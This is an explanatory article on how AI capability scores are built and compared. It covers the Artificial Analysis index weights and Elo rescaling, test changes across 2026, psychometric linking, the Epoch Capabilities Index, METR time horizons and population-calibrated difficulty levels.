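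| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf (100 tasks on long documents) | A model judge, with a rubric | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (132 tasks) | Tests and a model judge | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (66 command-line tasks) | Tests | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (70 research tasks) | Tests | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset (40 physics problems) | Automatic grading | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 (3,000 factual questions) | Answer key, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for not guessing | 15% |
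| General | HLE-Diamond (1,000 expert questions) | Answer key | 10% |

AI models judge the quality of work in three tests that make up 35% of the index. Programs score another 40%, and the last 25% comes from short answers that a model compares with an answer key.

No measurement can show that these are the right weights. Raschka's (2026) online gallery of language models lists category scores for Mistral Large 4 of 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in the general category. With equal weights, they average 26. If knowledge work counted for 55% and the other categories for 15% each, the model would score 32. If science counted for 55% instead, it would score 21. Artificial Analysis also publishes separate indexes for professions such as law and healthcare, each with its own weights.

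The score also depends on how long the model is allowed to think. Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5.0 of the index with 58 points at its highest effort setting, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026). At its lowest setting, it scored 23 points less, and a task cost $0.98 instead of $10.04. Comparing two models' index scores therefore makes little sense without knowing their effort settings.

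### From office work to index points

AA-Briefcase shows how many decisions go into turning a piece of work into a score on the index. Its tasks belong to four simulated business projects, with nearly 2,000 source files such as emails, spreadsheets and meeting transcripts. A model might have to write a board presentation from files that contradict each other.

A model judge marks each deliverable against a list of pass-or-fail checks. Judges also compare it with another model's deliverable for the same task, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation. Each panel has one judge from Anthropic, one from OpenAI and one from Google, but only one of them gives each verdict. The same judge always marks a given check, so a strict judge is equally strict with every model. A judge that favours its own developer's models could still raise their scores on the checks it marks.

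Software turns the rubric results into artificial matches between models so that they can be combined with the comparisons. If it counts only which model is ahead, meeting 12 of 20 checks against another model's 11 counts the same as meeting 19 against 3. Like other Elo ratings, the combined rating also doesn't show how good the work is. In Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), Claude Fable 5 had the highest rating in June but met every check on only 3% of tasks.

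Artificial Analysis fits the ratings with Crowd-BT, a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for unreliable judges. If the stronger model deserves to win with probability p and a judge reports the deserved winner with probability η, then

P(the judge picks the stronger model) = η × p + (1 − η) × (1 − p)

Suppose the judges pick model A over model B 86.8% of the time. The ordinary formula gives A a lead of 327 points. If η is 0.95, meaning that the judges pick the right model 95% of the time, A should have won 90.9% of the comparisons, which is a lead of 400 points. Artificial Analysis says that switching to Crowd-BT this autumn largely preserved the ranking, but the switch did change the distances between ratings, which the index also uses.

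The company fixes GPT-5.5, at medium effort, at 1000 and converts every rating into a number between 0 and 1:

rescaled score = (Elo − 500) / 2000

Ratings below 500 count as 0 and ratings above 2500 count as 1. AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, so a rating of 1500 adds 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 points to the index, and each further 100 Elo adds 0.75.

Setting GPT-5.5 at 1100 instead of 1000 would give almost every model 0.75 more points and leave their order unchanged, but changing the range can reorder them. Suppose X leads Y by 200 Elo on AA-Briefcase, while Y is 1.8 index points ahead on the other eight tests combined. X's lead is worth 1.5 points, so Y has the higher index score. If the company divided by 1500 instead of 2000, X's lead would be worth 2 points and X would have the higher score.

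Ratings can also shift as new models join the comparisons. To keep the index steady, Artificial Analysis freezes the rating it uses for each model when it adds that model. Raschka points out that readers therefore can't always reproduce a total from the ratings on the website. Freezing is reasonable, but two models' index scores may then be based on ratings from different months.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* gave the leader in early December, Claude Sonnet 5.5, a rating of 1811, plus or minus about 10 points. That looks very precise for 91 tasks, many of which share files. If two equally good models were compared once on each task, the difference between their ratings would have a standard error of 36 points. As with GDPval-AA, further comparisons do not add tasks, so the uncertainty about office work in general must be larger than the published margin.

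### A year of changing tests

None of the nine tests was in the index in January in its present form.

| Version in 2026 | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0, January | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 |
| 4.1, June | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom, IFBench |
| 4.2, September | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond |
| 4.3, September | AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | τ³-Banking, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
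| 5.0, October | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2 | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, the first CritPt |

The Decoder reported that the highest score on the Artificial Analysis index fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 launched. The highest score was 63 in August, 53 under version 4.3 and 58 under version 5.0. Models improved throughout, so the falls came from harder tests.

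The company had good reasons for these changes. Leading models scored so high on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, that it no longer separated them. Artificial Analysis (2026) also wanted to make it harder for developers to train for the tests, so it raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% in version 4.1 to 60% in version 5.0. As with FrontierCode, though, outsiders can't check the private material for faulty items.

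The new tests may have affected some groups of models more than others. IT之家 reports that the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader under version 4.3 and 12 points behind under version 5.0. The site says the gap widened because private questions removed points that developers had gained by optimising for public ones. This is plausible, but version 5.0 also gave more weight to long practical tasks, and some of the leading models were new. Running the same models on the public and private questions of a single test would show how much keeping questions private affects scores.

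### What it takes to link two tests

American schools had a similar problem in the 1990s, when states and publishers had many different tests. Congress asked the National Research Council whether a single scale could make the results comparable. The council's report, *Uncommon Measures*, concluded that such a scale was not feasible for the full range of tests then in use.

Testing specialists distinguish several kinds of link. Robert Linn described them in a 1993 article, roughly as follows:

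| Link | What it needs | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Equating | Tests of the same ability with similar reliability | Interchangeable scores |
| Calibration | Tests of the same ability that differ in reliability or difficulty | A shared scale, with more precise scores from some tests than others |
| Prediction | Tests whose scores are correlated | A best guess at one score from the other |
| Statistical moderation | Score distributions from comparable groups | Scores that hold the same relative position |

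Equating is the most demanding way to link scores from different tests. Once scores are equated, it should make no difference to anyone which test they take, and the conversion should be the same for every group of test takers.

A prediction cannot serve as a conversion table, because each prediction moves towards the average. If two tests both have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and their scores have a correlation of 0.6, a model that scores 70 on test A has a predicted score of 50 + 0.6 × 20 = 62 on test B. But a model that scores 62 on B has a predicted score of about 57 on A, not 70.

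By these standards, Artificial Analysis has not equated the versions of its index. Someone could run the same models on versions 4.3 and 5.0 and match the scores, but this would only be prediction or moderation because the tests cover different abilities. If the new tests widened the gap for open-weight models, a conversion that worked for closed models would give open ones scores that were too high.

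The weighted average counts a ten-point gain on HLE-Diamond the same as a ten-point gain on CritPt, because both tests have a weight of 10%. This is a legitimate way to build a summary, like a university's rule for combining course marks, but it does not link the nine tests to each other or show that the two gains reflect equal amounts of ability.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, offer a statistical alternative that does not require every model to take the same tests. They estimate the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties at the same time:

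expected score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b describes how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores. This resembles a chess rating system, except that models are matched against benchmarks instead of each other.

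Models that have taken more than one benchmark hold the scale together. Suppose three models have these scores:

| | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not tested |
| Model B | 88% | 12% |
| Model C | not tested | 50% |

For simplicity, let α be 1 for both benchmarks and set the old one's difficulty at 0. Model A's capability is then 0 and B's is 2, since σ(2) = 0.88. B's 12% on the new benchmark puts that benchmark's difficulty at 4, so C's capability is also 4. The equation predicts that C would score 98% on the old benchmark and A would score 2% on the new one, although nobody has run either test.

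This chain depends entirely on model B. If B had seen some of the old benchmark's answers in training and scored 95%, its estimated capability would rise to 2.9, and the estimates for the new benchmark and model C would both rise to 4.9. C's estimate would increase by almost a full unit even though its own score had not changed. Estimating α as well requires several overlapping models, which also limits how much one misleading result can distort the estimates.

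Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on 41 benchmarks. The equation doesn't determine the scale's zero point or unit size, so Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is nearly as wide as the average gap between the best open-weight and closed models in 2026, which Epoch AI put at 8 points.

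Scores calculated with the same method are not always on the same scale. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's software and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to *Epoch AI*, a web page that summarises the work, Anthropic's values are not comparable with Epoch AI's because too few results connect the internal and public benchmarks.

### When benchmarks measure different abilities

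The equation gives each model a single capability value, as if every benchmark measured the same thing. One value can summarise a lot, because scores on many benchmarks tend to rise together. But it cannot explain why Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in the October results, at 67%, and only 37% on HLE-Diamond, where Claude Opus 5.5 had 68%.

In such cases the fitted value is a compromise that depends on which benchmarks are in the collection. If 30 of 41 benchmarks test coding, a model that is good at coding will get a higher value than an equally uneven model that is good at something else. Artificial Analysis publishes its weights, whereas the weights in this method result from the choice of benchmarks and the fit. Missing results make the problem worse, because if a developer reports only coding scores for a model that codes well, the method assumes that the model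 is equally strong everywhere.

In Linn's terms, the method achieves calibration if the benchmarks measure a single ability, and something closer to prediction if they don't. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary of the research, calls the method an early attempt. Google DeepMind, whose models are among those on the scale, funded the work and collaborated on it.

Claims about the speed of progress also assume that a point means the same at the top of a scale as at the bottom. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. On METR's time horizon, which uses a different unit, the comparable acceleration was 40%, in October 2024. Finding it on both scales makes the acceleration more believable, but its size depends on the scale. METR has since used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice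 as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times for this estimate.

Artificial Analysis adopted a similar method in October for a separate Progress Index, which places models released years apart on one scale. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 had 368 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, according to HeadTopics. These points are not comparable with those of the Intelligence Index, but Raschka expressed the gap as a time lag instead. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public, its score matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model released 64 days earlier. Stretching the scale would not change this lag, because it depends only on how the models rank.

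### Human working time as a unit

METR's time horizon measures models by the length of the tasks they can do, where length means the time a skilled person needs. A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. To find it, METR times people on tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve:

chance of success = σ(β × log₂(horizon / human time))

β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a horizon of four hours and a β of 0.69, each doubling of task length halves the odds of success:

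| Human time | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

A four-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can reliably do half a day's work. It also doesn't mean that the model runs for four hours. An Anthropic analysis reposted by Ftrain makes this point about Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon METR put at nearly five hours.

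This scale is useful because very different tests can share it. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the original study, from March 2025, combined three sets of tasks. One had 66 software tasks that take people between one and 30 seconds, and another had research problems on which experts can still make progress after eight hours. No single benchmark could have covered both GPT-2, from 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months.

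More recent figures are higher but imprecise. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, fitted a trend to METR's data up to September 1, 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US offerings* reports that Mozilla's trend put closed models at 8 to 12 hours, with a doubling time of 5.5 months. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 had run from under two hours to more than 20 hours. Such intervals are widest at the upper end because there are few very long tasks. If a model succeeds on most of the longest ones, the data can't show where its success rate would fall to 50%.

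The unit also depends on whose work METR times. If newcomers to a codebase take three times as long as its regular developers, timing newcomers would triple every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than the number of hours.

A more serious objection is that long tasks differ from short ones in more than length. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, a 2025 forum post, argues that METR's long tasks also require more specialised knowledge and better problem-solving, so the horizon mixes several abilities. In the Remote Labor Index, longer freelance projects were no harder for AI, which suggests that the relationship between length and difficulty may not hold outside the kinds of work METR tests.

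### Calibrating tests to the world's population

Other comparisons with humans depend just as much on which people are tested. On GPQA Diamond, Artificial Analysis reports average scores of 65% for experts with doctorates and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. A model that scores 50% is therefore above or below "human level" depending on which group it is compared with.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose using everyone in the world as the reference group. They took questions with known human results from school surveys such as PISA and from tests of reasoning. A language model rated how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. It also estimated how many people worldwide would answer correctly, given differences in age, schooling and language between the world and the original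 sample. That proportion, p, determines the question's level:

level = −log_B(p)

If B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in 100 can answer is at level 2. If 40% of the pupils in a survey answered a question correctly, but the model estimates that only 20% of all people would, the question's level rises from 0.40 to 0.70. Romero and colleagues estimate a separate B for each ability so that, for example, level 3 in reasoning is as rare among people as level 3 in knowledge. On the adjusted scales, current AI systems are further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities.

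The researchers checked the estimates by having the language model predict a whole sample's results from those of a subgroup. The best versions of the method made small errors and mostly kept the questions in the right order. This is encouraging, but the final step, from survey to world population, remains unchecked because nobody has tested a representative sample of the world. The highest levels are especially uncertain. With a B of 10, one person in 100,000 could answer a level 5 question, so a sample of 10,000 people would usually include nobody who could.

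Rarity is also different from difficulty. If one person in 5,000 speaks a language, a simple question about its grammar would be at level 3.7, although any child who speaks it could answer. Most people would fail at professional work, such as the code changes in FrontierCode, because they lack the training, so a world average would be little help in judging whether a model could replace a trained programmer. It would be much more useful to compare the model with programmers who attempted the same tasks under the same conditions.
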